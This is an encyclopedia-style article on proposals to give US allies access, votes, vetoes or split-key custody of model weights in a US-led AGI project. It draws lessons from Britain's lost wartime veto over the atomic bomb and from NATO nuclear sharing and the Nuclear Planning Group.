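# Proposals for allied participation in governing a US-led AGI project

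## What allies could share in an American AGI project

Proposals for allied participation in a US-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give democratic allies of the United States a share in the project's control, work or proceeds. These allies are chiefly the other NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. American companies make the most capable AI systems, and a government whose economy or armed forces may come to depend on those systems has reason to want some say over them. The proposals differ on how much say allies would have, and over what. No US-led AGI project with seats for allies exists.

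### AGI, models, weights and compute

AGI is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every cognitive area. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a draft plan by the research organisation Forethought for a project under a coalition of democracies, sets a stricter test. It counts a system as AGI only when the system can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans, at any level of expertise. A treaty whose terms change once AGI arrives would therefore change on different dates under the two definitions. Forethought's draft treaty would, if necessary, have an expert committee decide whether AGI has arrived.

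A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output is good. The finished weights fit on storage devices that a person could carry, and anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards without asking the developer.

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is much harder to move or hide. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that governments can track and control the location and ownership of compute in ways they cannot with data. Plans for sharing control therefore tend to focus on the weights and the data centres.

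### Three forms of a US-led project

A US-led AGI project is any effort to build AGI that the US government runs, funds or directs. The project's form determines who could grant an ally anything.

In the loosest form of the project, private companies keep building models at their own expense while the government tests the models, sets rules and perhaps delays a release. The companies keep the weights and the profits. Washington could invite an allied government to take part in the testing or rule-making, but it could not give that government a share of the companies' profits.

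A public-private partnership goes further. The state contributes money, electricity, land or guaranteed purchases, and gets contractual rights or a stake in return. Forethought proposes an international version, in which an intergovernmental body would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI. The body would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Allies would hold their rights through this body, which would sign the contracts.

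The third form is a state project, in which the US government centralises AGI development under its direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse, who studies this case without taking a position on its likelihood or merit, places it at the extreme end of a spectrum of government involvement. She recommends a board of technical experts, authorised by Congress to approve or refuse key steps such as training a new model. An allied seat would matter most on a board like this. The forms overlap, though. She notes that a government that monopolised the necessary computing resources could in effect ban private frontier training without nationalising any company.

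The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, backed a state-run project in its 2024 report. It urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The US government has not set up such a programme for AGI.

### What allies might share

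Oversight is the most contested thing an ally could share. It means helping decide whether to train a system, what goals and limits to give it, and when and to whom to release it. Forethought's list of major decisions covers the model's basic aims, any release of weights, and deployment.

Staffing means seconding allied scientists or officials to the project. They would learn how the developers build and test the models, which outside users never learn, but they would have no authority over what the project does next.

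The project could also share profits without sharing control. Forethought's proposal would let companies buy equity in the project but give votes only to countries. It would reserve 10 per cent of the equity for countries that agree to stop training their own frontier models.

An ally could share compute by hosting some of the project's data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe that a Microsoft-built data centre in Kenya remains largely foreign-operated, and that the host does not automatically control the models inside. But they note that a host government can tax the operator, inspect the site and enforce rules on where data stays, and that it negotiates with a firm that has already invested in its territory. They also suggest that a bloc with even a single-digit percentage share of world compute could do real damage if it could credibly take that share offline. That power to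 disrupt would not give the bloc a part in designing the models.

Access falls short of all this, because a government with access can use or test a model only on terms that someone else sets and can withdraw. Buyers of most strategic goods can protect themselves by stockpiling, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues stress that this is impossible with AI capabilities. Even a model running in a local data centre falls behind without regular updates from its provider.

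### The scale of rights

The precedents and proposals are compared below on five rights, ordered from weakest to strongest. Most of the examples come from Forethought's plan, which has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

| Right | What the ally holds | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Permission to use or test a model, with no say over its making | Forethought would give countries that stop training frontier models cheap, restricted use of the project's systems. |
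| Consultation | A right to hear of a decision, and to comment, before another party makes it | Washington tells Tokyo about a planned training run, listens to its objections and goes ahead. |
| Minority vote | A formal vote that others can outweigh | Forethought gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, so Washington can settle alone any question that needs a simple majority. |
| Veto | The power to stop a decision by withholding consent | Major decisions in Forethought's plan need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, so any four of the nine can block one. |
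| Physical custody | Possession of something without which the system cannot run | Each founding member holds part of the encrypted weights, and nobody can decrypt them unless two thirds agree. |

In this example, the allies have a veto only as a group. Britain could not block a decision alone, or even with Canada and Australia. The United States can block a major decision by itself, because such decisions also need two thirds of the votes and it holds 52 per cent. The strength of an allied veto of this sort depends on the allies' ability to stay together under American pressure.

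Custody matters because votes and vetoes work only while the country that houses the machines respects them. Forethought's plan would put half of the project's data centres in the United States, so it also divides the weights and adds kill switches that the leadership of every founding member could use. Forethought says both measures are there in case the United States takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI.

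It is uncertain whether split-key custody would work, and Forethought proposes it only "if technically feasible". A model normally has to be decrypted while it runs, so once the members had combined their parts of the key to start it, the data centre's operator could copy the weights unless the chips themselves protected them. Even if custody worked, a key would only let an ally help keep a system switched off, without giving it any say in what the system does while running.

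### Where things stand in December 2026

American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the leading models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, China 14 per cent and the European Union less than 5 per cent. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world total. The national figures count compute by location, not ownership, so they may overstate how much Europe controls. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

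The gap in computing power between the US and its allies will not close soon. OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips by December 2025. The European Union has promised up to five "Gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each, but construction had not begun on any of them as of June 2026. The largest American technology companies were on course to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

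Allies are much stronger further up the supply chain. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States produce the most sophisticated chipmaking machines, and South Korea, Taiwan and the United States host the advanced factories. Taiwan is not usually counted as a US treaty ally, but the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are, and Forethought would make them founding members because of their role in chipmaking. The United States has an initiative, Pax Silica, to secure the supply chain with partner countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call it a good first step but find few signs of how the administration plans to turn it into a broader coalition.

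The US government gained more control over the leading AI companies during 2026. In May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) records that eight AI companies agreed the same month to deploy their systems on the military's classified networks. In June the administration temporarily cut allies off from leading American models. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models, but the administration kept the framework confidential. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the leading companies went to the White House in August to clear up confusion about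 the rules. In September a group of advocates was still asking the president to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). An allied government that wanted to join these reviews could not have learned what they involve from any official publication.

The most visible agreement between the US government and the AI industry is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The name refers to AI in general, as President Trump signed an order the same day telling the government to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as a single page that the president called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators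 and independent board oversight, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", and David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

On 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A White House task force is working on what should come next. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, with 120 days to finish, and commissioned a study of AI risk whose subjects include "model control and accountability". The United States therefore has the loosest of the three forms,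 with private companies under partial and mostly voluntary oversight. The Accord's six signatories are American companies, and no allied government is a party to it.

The Genesis Mission is the federal programme that, on paper, most resembles a national AI project. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But its purpose differs from the one the 2024 commission had in mind. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Department of Energy initiative that aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. It took on 297 projects in its first year, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy,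 2026). It relies on private developers for AI tools. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were contributing products and computing credits worth $2.4 billion.

Japan became the first country to join Genesis in June 2026. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* sets out the terms. Each government plans to invest $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams from twelve American national laboratories and twelve Japanese research institutions will use both countries' supercomputers to work on subjects such as fusion, quantum information and automated laboratories. This is the closest existing case of allied participation in an American AI programme. Although the two governments contribute equally, on the scale of rights the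 partnership amounts to access, through shared staff and machines. The frontier models stay with the companies that train them, and Japan's investment gives it no say over those models.

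## Britain's partnership in the wartime atomic bomb project

Britain's role in the Manhattan Project is the closest precedent for allied staff and an allied veto inside a secret American project, and it was far larger than Japan's role in Genesis. From 1943 British scientists worked inside the American laboratories, British officials sat on the committee that oversaw the project, and the president had promised not to use the bomb without British consent. By January 1948 Britain had lost nearly all of this. Close technical cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had built its own weapons.

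### How Britain won its terms

Britain began work on an atomic bomb in 1941, under the code name Tube Alloys, and at first its project was larger and more advanced than the American one. That August two American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, proposed a joint effort, but British officials did not take up the offer, a decision they regretted within a year. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Winston Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that the country would soon have little to bring to a merger.

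Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, thought that the United States was doing 90 per cent of the work and should share no more than it had to. In December 1942 President Roosevelt agreed to limit the exchange of information to what Britain could use during the war. Britain retaliated by withholding its scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether.

British planners estimated that building their own bomb would take about 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel, and that a uranium plant alone might cost £50 million. They saw little chance of finishing in time to affect the war in Europe, and advised first trying again to cooperate with Washington. By then Bush and Conant had decided that the help of a few British scientists was worth the risk of revealing weapon secrets. Churchill appealed to Roosevelt in person, and in July 1943 Roosevelt ordered the exchange to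 resume. Britain still had something to offer, but the terms it got depended largely on Roosevelt's goodwill.

### What the two leaders agreed

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against third parties "without each other's consent". Neither government could pass information about the project to anyone else unless the other agreed.

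These promises bound both sides, but the rule on information soon hurt Britain more than the United States. In 1944 the Americans learnt that Britain had secretly agreed to share nuclear information with France after the war in return for the use of French patents. Washington objected, and Britain broke its agreement with France.

Britain also agreed that the US president would decide what industrial or commercial benefits it could have after the war, because the United States was carrying most of the cost of production. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just". American officials had suspected the British of wanting to build a post-war industry on American research, but Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, told them that Britain's interest was in weapons rather than business.

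A Combined Policy Committee in Washington was to oversee the joint work. It had three American members, two British and one Canadian, although Canada had not signed the agreement. It was to agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant. The leaders gave it no voting rule and left it under the control of the respective governments, so it could not overrule the US government. On the morning of the first meeting, Stimson learned he was its chairman. The committee met only eight times in its first two years.

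General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, kept day-to-day control. He let people learn only what their own work required, and the agreement gave him enough discretion to apply this policy to the British. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange all information. Scientists could exchange ideas fully with others working on the same part of the research. Exchanges about the design and operation of the large plants, where most of the money went, would depend on whatever ad hoc arrangements seemed necessary to finish the bomb quickly.

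### The British mission

The largest British group worked at Berkeley, California, on separating the explosive form of uranium with magnets. It grew to 35 people, including several Australians and New Zealanders, and had complete access to that part of the project. Its leader, Mark Oliphant, ran the Berkeley laboratory when the American director was away. A British team of 16 arrived in December 1943 to advise on gaseous diffusion, another method of separation. They told the Americans that their plant would probably not reach full production before the end of 1946. This caused offence, and most of the team went home in January. The plant was producing enriched uranium by June 1945.

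British scientists worked in most divisions at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed and built, and four of them led groups. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, called their collaboration "absolutely essential" to its work. Groves thought British help was useful but not vital, though he conceded that without Britain's active and continuing interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

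The Americans kept the British at Los Alamos out of plutonium chemistry and metallurgy. They also refused to give the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal any data from the plutonium production reactors at Hanford or information on how to separate plutonium. When Britain later built its own bomb, the British veterans of Los Alamos supplied much of the expertise, but plutonium metallurgy was one of the important gaps.

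British scientists gained some influence over the project by working inside it. William Penney sat on the committee that chose which Japanese cities to bomb. Oliphant pressed unsuccessfully for a larger electromagnetic plant. None of them could settle questions of policy, for which Britain had to rely on its right of consent.

### How Britain gave its consent

The Americans asked for British consent before they used the bomb. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, one of the British members of the Combined Policy Committee, warned London that Washington would soon need an answer. The historian Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, describes a minor discussion between Churchill and Anderson about the wording. Churchill initialled his approval on 1 July. Three days later Wilson told a meeting at the Pentagon that his government agreed, according to the U.S. State Department's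 *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). The consent covered any atomic attack on Japan, so Washington did not need to ask again before bombing Nagasaki.

Historians disagree about why Britain agreed so readily to the use of the bomb. The official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, argued that British leaders knew they were too weak to do more than approve an American decision, and hoped that being helpful would keep the partnership going after the war. Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein put more weight on Churchill's aims, arguing that he wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and had no wish to obstruct its use.

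Hymans objects that both accounts treat Britain as having a single considered view. Churchill refused to brief the full cabinet or the chiefs of staff, and wrote "What can they do about it?" on one of Anderson's requests to inform more people. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima, had known nothing about the weapon. Those who did know had doubts. Anderson was deeply concerned about its use, and Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. In 1944 Anderson and Halifax had helped the physicist Niels Bohr put the case for international control to Churchill, who scolded Bohr and would not listen.

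A British refusal might not have stopped the bombing. But Hymans makes a good case that Britain had more leverage in the spring and summer of 1944, when American thinking was still unsettled, and that Churchill alone prevented his officials from using it. The project's secrecy made this easier, since hardly anyone in London knew enough to challenge him. An ally with a veto over an AGI project could have the same problem if only its head of government and a few advisers were allowed to know what the project was doing.

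### How Britain lost its rights

Roosevelt and Churchill signed a short memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944. This promise was even more personal than the first, and it should have protected Britain after the war. Under the memorandum, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), full collaboration for military and commercial purposes was to continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so on paper the United States could not end the partnership without Britain's consent.

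Roosevelt's advisers had no part in the Hyde Park memorandum. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush (1944) complained a few days later that the president was discussing post-war relations with Britain in front of Cherwell without first taking advice. He suspected that Roosevelt had also signed the political clauses at Quebec without full advice. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the Hyde Park memorandum did not bind his successors. When Wilson mentioned it that June, the Americans could not find their copy. The British sent a photocopy, but Groves questioned whether it was genuine. The original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, where someone had apparently filed it thinking that Tube Alloys had to do with naval equipment.

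In November 1945 President Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a new statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". Groves and Anderson also drafted terms that would have reduced Britain's right of consent to a right of prior consultation. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* for that December show the Americans regarded the draft only as a "preliminary working paper". The two sides never turned it into an agreement, so Britain kept its right of consent for two more years.

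The cooperation did not last. Gordon Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, traces the quarrel over what the leaders had meant by "full and effective cooperation". Attlee argued that Britain had given up atomic work at home for the joint project and was entitled to the information it needed to start again. Truman replied that the phrase covered basic science, not the design of plants, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. The Americans also did not want plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain, and they feared that they would have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, which could upset the talks there on international control.

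Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which barred the government from giving "restricted data" to any foreign country, including Britain. The act came into force at the start of 1947. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before, and the last British government employee left Los Alamos in April.

Congress had passed the Act without knowing of either wartime agreement. The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy first learned the Quebec terms in May 1947. A Soviet agent had reported them to Moscow on 4 September 1943, about two weeks after Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement.

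Its members were appalled that another country could veto the use of American weapons. A *Memorandum of Conversation* from November 1947 by James Forrestal, then secretary of defense, describes a meeting with two of them, Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper. The senators wrongly believed that Canada had a veto too. Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett told them that his department meant to scrap the consent clause and to obtain most of Britain's uranium. Vandenberg answered that if the department failed, he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain under the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe. In a telegram the next month, Lovett (1947) explained that concern in Congress had forced the department to bring the talks forward.

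Uranium was Britain's strongest remaining bargaining advantage. Since July 1946 Britain and the United States had split new ore equally, so Britain was building up stocks well beyond its needs while the American programme ran short. But Britain needed American aid more than spare ore. On 7 January 1948 the American, British and Canadian governments replaced the Quebec terms with the modus vivendi. Britain gave up its right of consent and let the United States have most of the available uranium. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. Arneson acknowledged that the Americans shared less than the British would have liked, and gave the 1946 Act as the reason.

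Congress would very probably have refused to approve the consent clause if Roosevelt had asked it to in 1943. Secrecy made the veto possible, but it also meant that nobody in Congress had agreed to it or had reason to defend it. In *Mr. Lovett's remarks to JCCAE*, Lovett told the Joint Committee he was glad that its members now knew the American position, "as was not formerly the case". An allied veto over an AGI project would be similarly vulnerable if it rested only on a president's word.

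### Fuchs and an unwritten promise

The two governments opened talks on closer cooperation in the autumn of 1949. *Atomic Shield*, the official American history by Hewlett and Duncan, lists the outcome as "Fuchs and failure, 1950". Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had come over with the British mission, worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 until June 1946. Bethe thought him one of the most valuable people in his division there. In February 1950 the British arrested Fuchs for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

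Fuchs did not cause the break, though his case is an obvious warning for any AI project that takes in foreign staff. Britain had lost its wartime access three years before his arrest and its right of consent two years before. The earlier spy case of the British physicist Alan Nunn May had already made sharing hard to defend in 1946. In a poll of September 1949, 72 per cent of Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets with England. Fuchs's exposure then gave opponents such as Hickenlooper a strong argument against letting Britain back in.

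Attlee tried to recover at least a right to be consulted. He flew to Washington in December 1950, during the Korean War, after Truman's remarks to the press suggested he might use the bomb in China. Jessup (1950) reports in a *Memorandum for the Record* that Truman promised not to use the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it better. American officials had advised against any commitment that restricted the United States, and in a communiqué the next day the two leaders stated only that Truman wished to keep Attlee informed. The Americans then asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own files.

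### How cooperation returned

In January 1947, days after the McMahon Act came into force, a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb. Britain tested one in October 1952 and hoped this would impress the Americans enough to restore the partnership. It did not, and within weeks the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device. Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear design in November 1957.

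Congress amended the atomic energy law the following year. The new terms allowed the president to share weapon designs only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, a test that only Britain could then meet. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it has let them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information ever since. Britain's weapons programme made it eligible, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 had made Washington keener to pool scientific work with its allies.

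Britain's experience counts against one part of Forethought's plan, which would reserve equity in the AGI project for countries that stop training their own frontier models. Britain made a similar trade in 1943, when it put its own project aside to join the American one. In a Commons debate (Hansard, 1951), one speaker complained that Britain had "handed over to America a great national asset". The trade was reasonable at the time, since Britain could not have finished a bomb during the war and its scientists came home with knowledge they could not have got elsewhere. But Washington later withdrew, and Britain took more than eleven years to rebuild a programme that gave it something to bargain with. An ally that had stopped training frontier models could fall hopelessly behind in much less time.

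Under the 1958 agreement, Britain regained access to American designs and materials, on better terms than any other ally, but not the veto it had held in 1943 over the use of American weapons.

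## NATO nuclear sharing and the Nuclear Planning Group

Most NATO allies never had a right like the one Britain gave up in 1948. Several of them host American nuclear bombs and have aircraft and trained crews to drop them, an arrangement called nuclear sharing. Since 1966 the allies have discussed the policy behind it in a committee of defence ministers, the Nuclear Planning Group. Together, these arrangements show how much influence an ally can have over a weapon that the United States controls.

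### How sharing works

In peacetime the United States keeps B61-12 gravity bombs in underground vaults at air bases in Europe. American personnel guard and maintain them, and NATO describes American control and custody as "absolute". At most of the bases, the host country's air force would deliver the bombs. It trains crews for the nuclear role and buys dual-capable aircraft, which are fighters that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. The allies practise every year, without live weapons, in an exercise called Steadfast Noon.

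Each bomb has an electronic lock, called a permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. In 1960, members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had earlier objected strongly to Britain's veto, toured bases in Europe. They found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded in one case by a single American sentry. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962.

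In a war, the allies would first discuss using the bombs, if there was time. The American president would then have to authorise their release. The American custodians at the base would receive the codes, unlock the bombs and hand them over to the allied crews. A host government would control a nuclear weapon only after this handover, and only for a single flight.

Transferring US nuclear weapons to allies raises a legal problem, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to transfer them to anyone. The United States has argued that no transfer takes place until war breaks out, when the treaty would no longer apply. NATO considers nuclear sharing fully consistent with the treaty and points out that sharing was in place before the treaty negotiations began.

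An ally can refuse to host the bombs, and it can refuse to fly the mission, since its pilots answer to their own government. Canada gave up its nuclear role in 1984, and the last American bombs left Greece in 2001. But an ally cannot use a bomb by itself or stop the United States from launching a nuclear strike without it. If Belgium kept its jets on the ground, the president could still send an American bomber or fire a missile from a submarine.

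Even the right to refuse to host nuclear weapons is harder to use than it looks. The German coalition that took office in 2009 wanted the American bombs removed from the country. It could have insisted, but it did not want to break with the allies who preferred to keep them, and NATO's 2012 nuclear posture review left them in place.

### Where the bombs are

Neither NATO nor the United States publishes the number of US nuclear bombs in Europe, so the available figures are estimates by outside researchers. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that there were 100 to 120 in January 2026. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, published that March, counts about 100 at six bases in five countries, and perhaps 20 more in Britain.

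| Base | Host | Who would deliver the bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel | Belgium | Belgian air force |
| Büchel | Germany | German air force |
| Ghedi | Italy | Italian air force |
| Aviano | Italy | US Air Force |
| Volkel | Netherlands | Dutch air force |
| Incirlik | Türkiye | US aircraft, which would first have to fly in |
| Lakenheath | Britain | US Air Force, if bombs are there |

The evidence on whether there are US nuclear bombs at Lakenheath is mixed. The pattern of a military flight in 2025 suggested a delivery of bombs, but the Americans had not finished building the secure facilities the base would need. Greece hosts no bombs but keeps a reserve squadron for the nuclear role.

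By January 2025 the United States had finished replacing its older nuclear bombs in Europe with the B61-12. Its guided tail makes it more accurate, so planners can choose a smaller explosion for the same target. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy 12 nuclear-capable F-35A fighters and join the sharing mission. The aircraft should give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role from the early 2030s, for the first time since 1998. Britain already has its own submarine-launched nuclear missiles, so it evidently sees some value in nuclear sharing beyond access to a weapon.

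More countries may follow. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Washington was open to placing nuclear forces in additional European countries, though a source said no agreement was imminent (Höller 2026, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*). Poland and Lithuania confirmed that they were in talks about a nuclear role (Ciobanu, McNeil and Toropin 2026, *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence*), but Poland denied any plan to host weapons. The talks came while the Trump administration was trying to reduce America's part in Europe's conventional defence. Governments that fear the Americans might leave have reason to want American bombs on their territory, along with the Americans who guard them.

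### Why the Multilateral Force failed

In the early 1960s the United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris nuclear missiles, with sailors from at least three countries on each ship. The members would own the ships and missiles jointly and share the cost. Washington chiefly wanted to give West Germany a part in nuclear defence so that it would not want a bomb of its own.

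Sailors from several NATO navies served together successfully on an American destroyer in a trial that began in 1964, but agreeing on who could fire the missiles was harder. The American plan required Washington's consent for any launch, so the allies would have been paying for a fleet they could not use independently, while the United States kept a far larger arsenal outside it. If Washington had ever given up its veto, West Germany would have had a share in an independent nuclear force. Some Germans hoped for this, but the prospect alarmed the Soviet Union and several of Germany's neighbours.

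West Germany was the only major ally that strongly supported the fleet. France refused to take part. Britain, anxious to protect its own nuclear force, suggested a looser alternative in 1964. The Soviet Union made the fleet an obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Congress showed little enthusiasm. President Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964, and the plan faded.

Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, proposed an alternative to joint ownership of nuclear weapons, in which the United States would share information and planning but leave the weapons where they were. He chaired a special committee of defense ministers that recommended permanent consultation, and NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. West Germany got a permanent seat, gave up on joint ownership and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

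### What the Group decides

Seven defence ministers attended the first meeting of the Nuclear Planning Group, in Washington in April 1967. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, only seven countries sat on the Group at a time. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and the other eligible allies took turns in the remaining three, for a year each. The rotation ended in 1979. Every NATO member except France now belongs, whether or not it has or hosts nuclear weapons.

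A staff group of national officials prepares the ministers' meetings. A second body, the High Level Group, brings together senior policy officials from the capitals to advise on planning, the placing of forces and the safety of the weapons. The Secretary General of NATO chairs the ministers' meetings, but the United States chairs the High Level Group, which develops most of the detailed advice.

The Group decides by consensus, so a proposal passes without a vote if no member objects. A government that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can record a reservation, as Denmark and Greece sometimes did, according to walberque's *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués*. The consensus rule gives a small country some power over what NATO adopts as common policy, but none over what the United States does on its own.

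Within those limits, the allies have had considerable influence on NATO's nuclear policy. In 1969 the Nuclear Planning Group agreed guidelines, drafted by British and German officials, on how NATO might first use nuclear weapons in a European war. The High Level Group did much of the planning behind NATO's 1979 decision to deploy 572 new American missiles in Europe. That deployment needed allied agreement because the missiles had to be based on allied soil. In 1983 ministers agreed to withdraw 1,400 warheads. At the Nuclear Planning Group's June 2026 session, ministers agreed to modernise NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning, according to NATO (2026).

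The Group has never had a vote that could compel or forbid the United States to use a nuclear weapon. In 1962, before the Group existed, Washington and London promised to consult the allies before using nuclear weapons, "time and circumstances permitting". NATO has said publicly that an allied nuclear mission would need the Group's explicit approval as well as the US president's authorisation. Because the Group decides by consensus, this appears to give each of its 31 members a veto, but only over missions flown for the alliance. Chatham House's *NATO nuclear policy* (2021) stresses that NATO owns no nuclear weapons and that the countries that do own them keep absolute control even over those assigned to the alliance.

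NATO also maintains that the allies have political control of all aspects of its nuclear deterrence "at all times". This is hard to reconcile with absolute American custody unless political control means only control of the alliance's common policy. On the scale of rights, the Group's members have consultation, and the host states can also withhold their aircraft and bases.

### France's absence

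France has never joined the Group. It tested its own bomb in 1960 and has kept all decisions about its nuclear forces to itself. When it returned to NATO's military command in 2009, after more than four decades outside, it stayed out of the Group.

France has no say in NATO's nuclear planning because it stays out of the Nuclear Planning Group, but it is not isolated. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and they set up a joint steering group. Kristensen and Korda report that when the steering group first met in December, France let British officials watch a French nuclear exercise for the first time. France could offer this access because, like Britain in 1958, it had its own weapons programme.

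### How far the analogy holds for AI

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that try to draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. They cover the early years of the atomic bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The review does not cover NATO nuclear sharing, although it is one of the few cases in which the United States let allies help handle a technology it meant to keep under its own control.

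Critics object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different for such comparisons to be useful. AI is software with uses across the whole economy, it changes quickly, and private companies build it. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still supply concepts, show which policies would fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She also considers it useful to find out why a nuclear arrangement would not work for AI. Nuclear sharing is a good case to study in this way because its custody rules depend heavily on the physical nature of a bomb.

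A guard can discover a stolen nuclear bomb by counting the ones that remain, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues on controlling computing power, which found no direct nuclear parallel to the danger of trained weights leaking.

Locks are also less useful for a model than for a bomb. A bomb can stay locked for its whole life, and NATO has never needed to unlock one in war, but a commercial model runs all day, so locking it presents the same difficulty as split-key custody. Hatz mentions a study by Ding (2024) that considers "Permissive Action Links for AI" in light of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with rivals. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies took close cooperation and a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing secrets. Allies would start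 with more trust than Washington and Moscow had, but they would face the same risk.

These differences matter most for hosting. The United States can leave a bomb in Belgium because a Belgian government that seized it would anger the United States and have only a locked weapon. But a government that seized a data centre while a model was running might get a working copy of the model. American guards could reduce the danger, but the United States would still have good reason to keep its most capable weights at home. Allies would then have no equivalent of the air bases and crews that made their agreement necessary in 1979.

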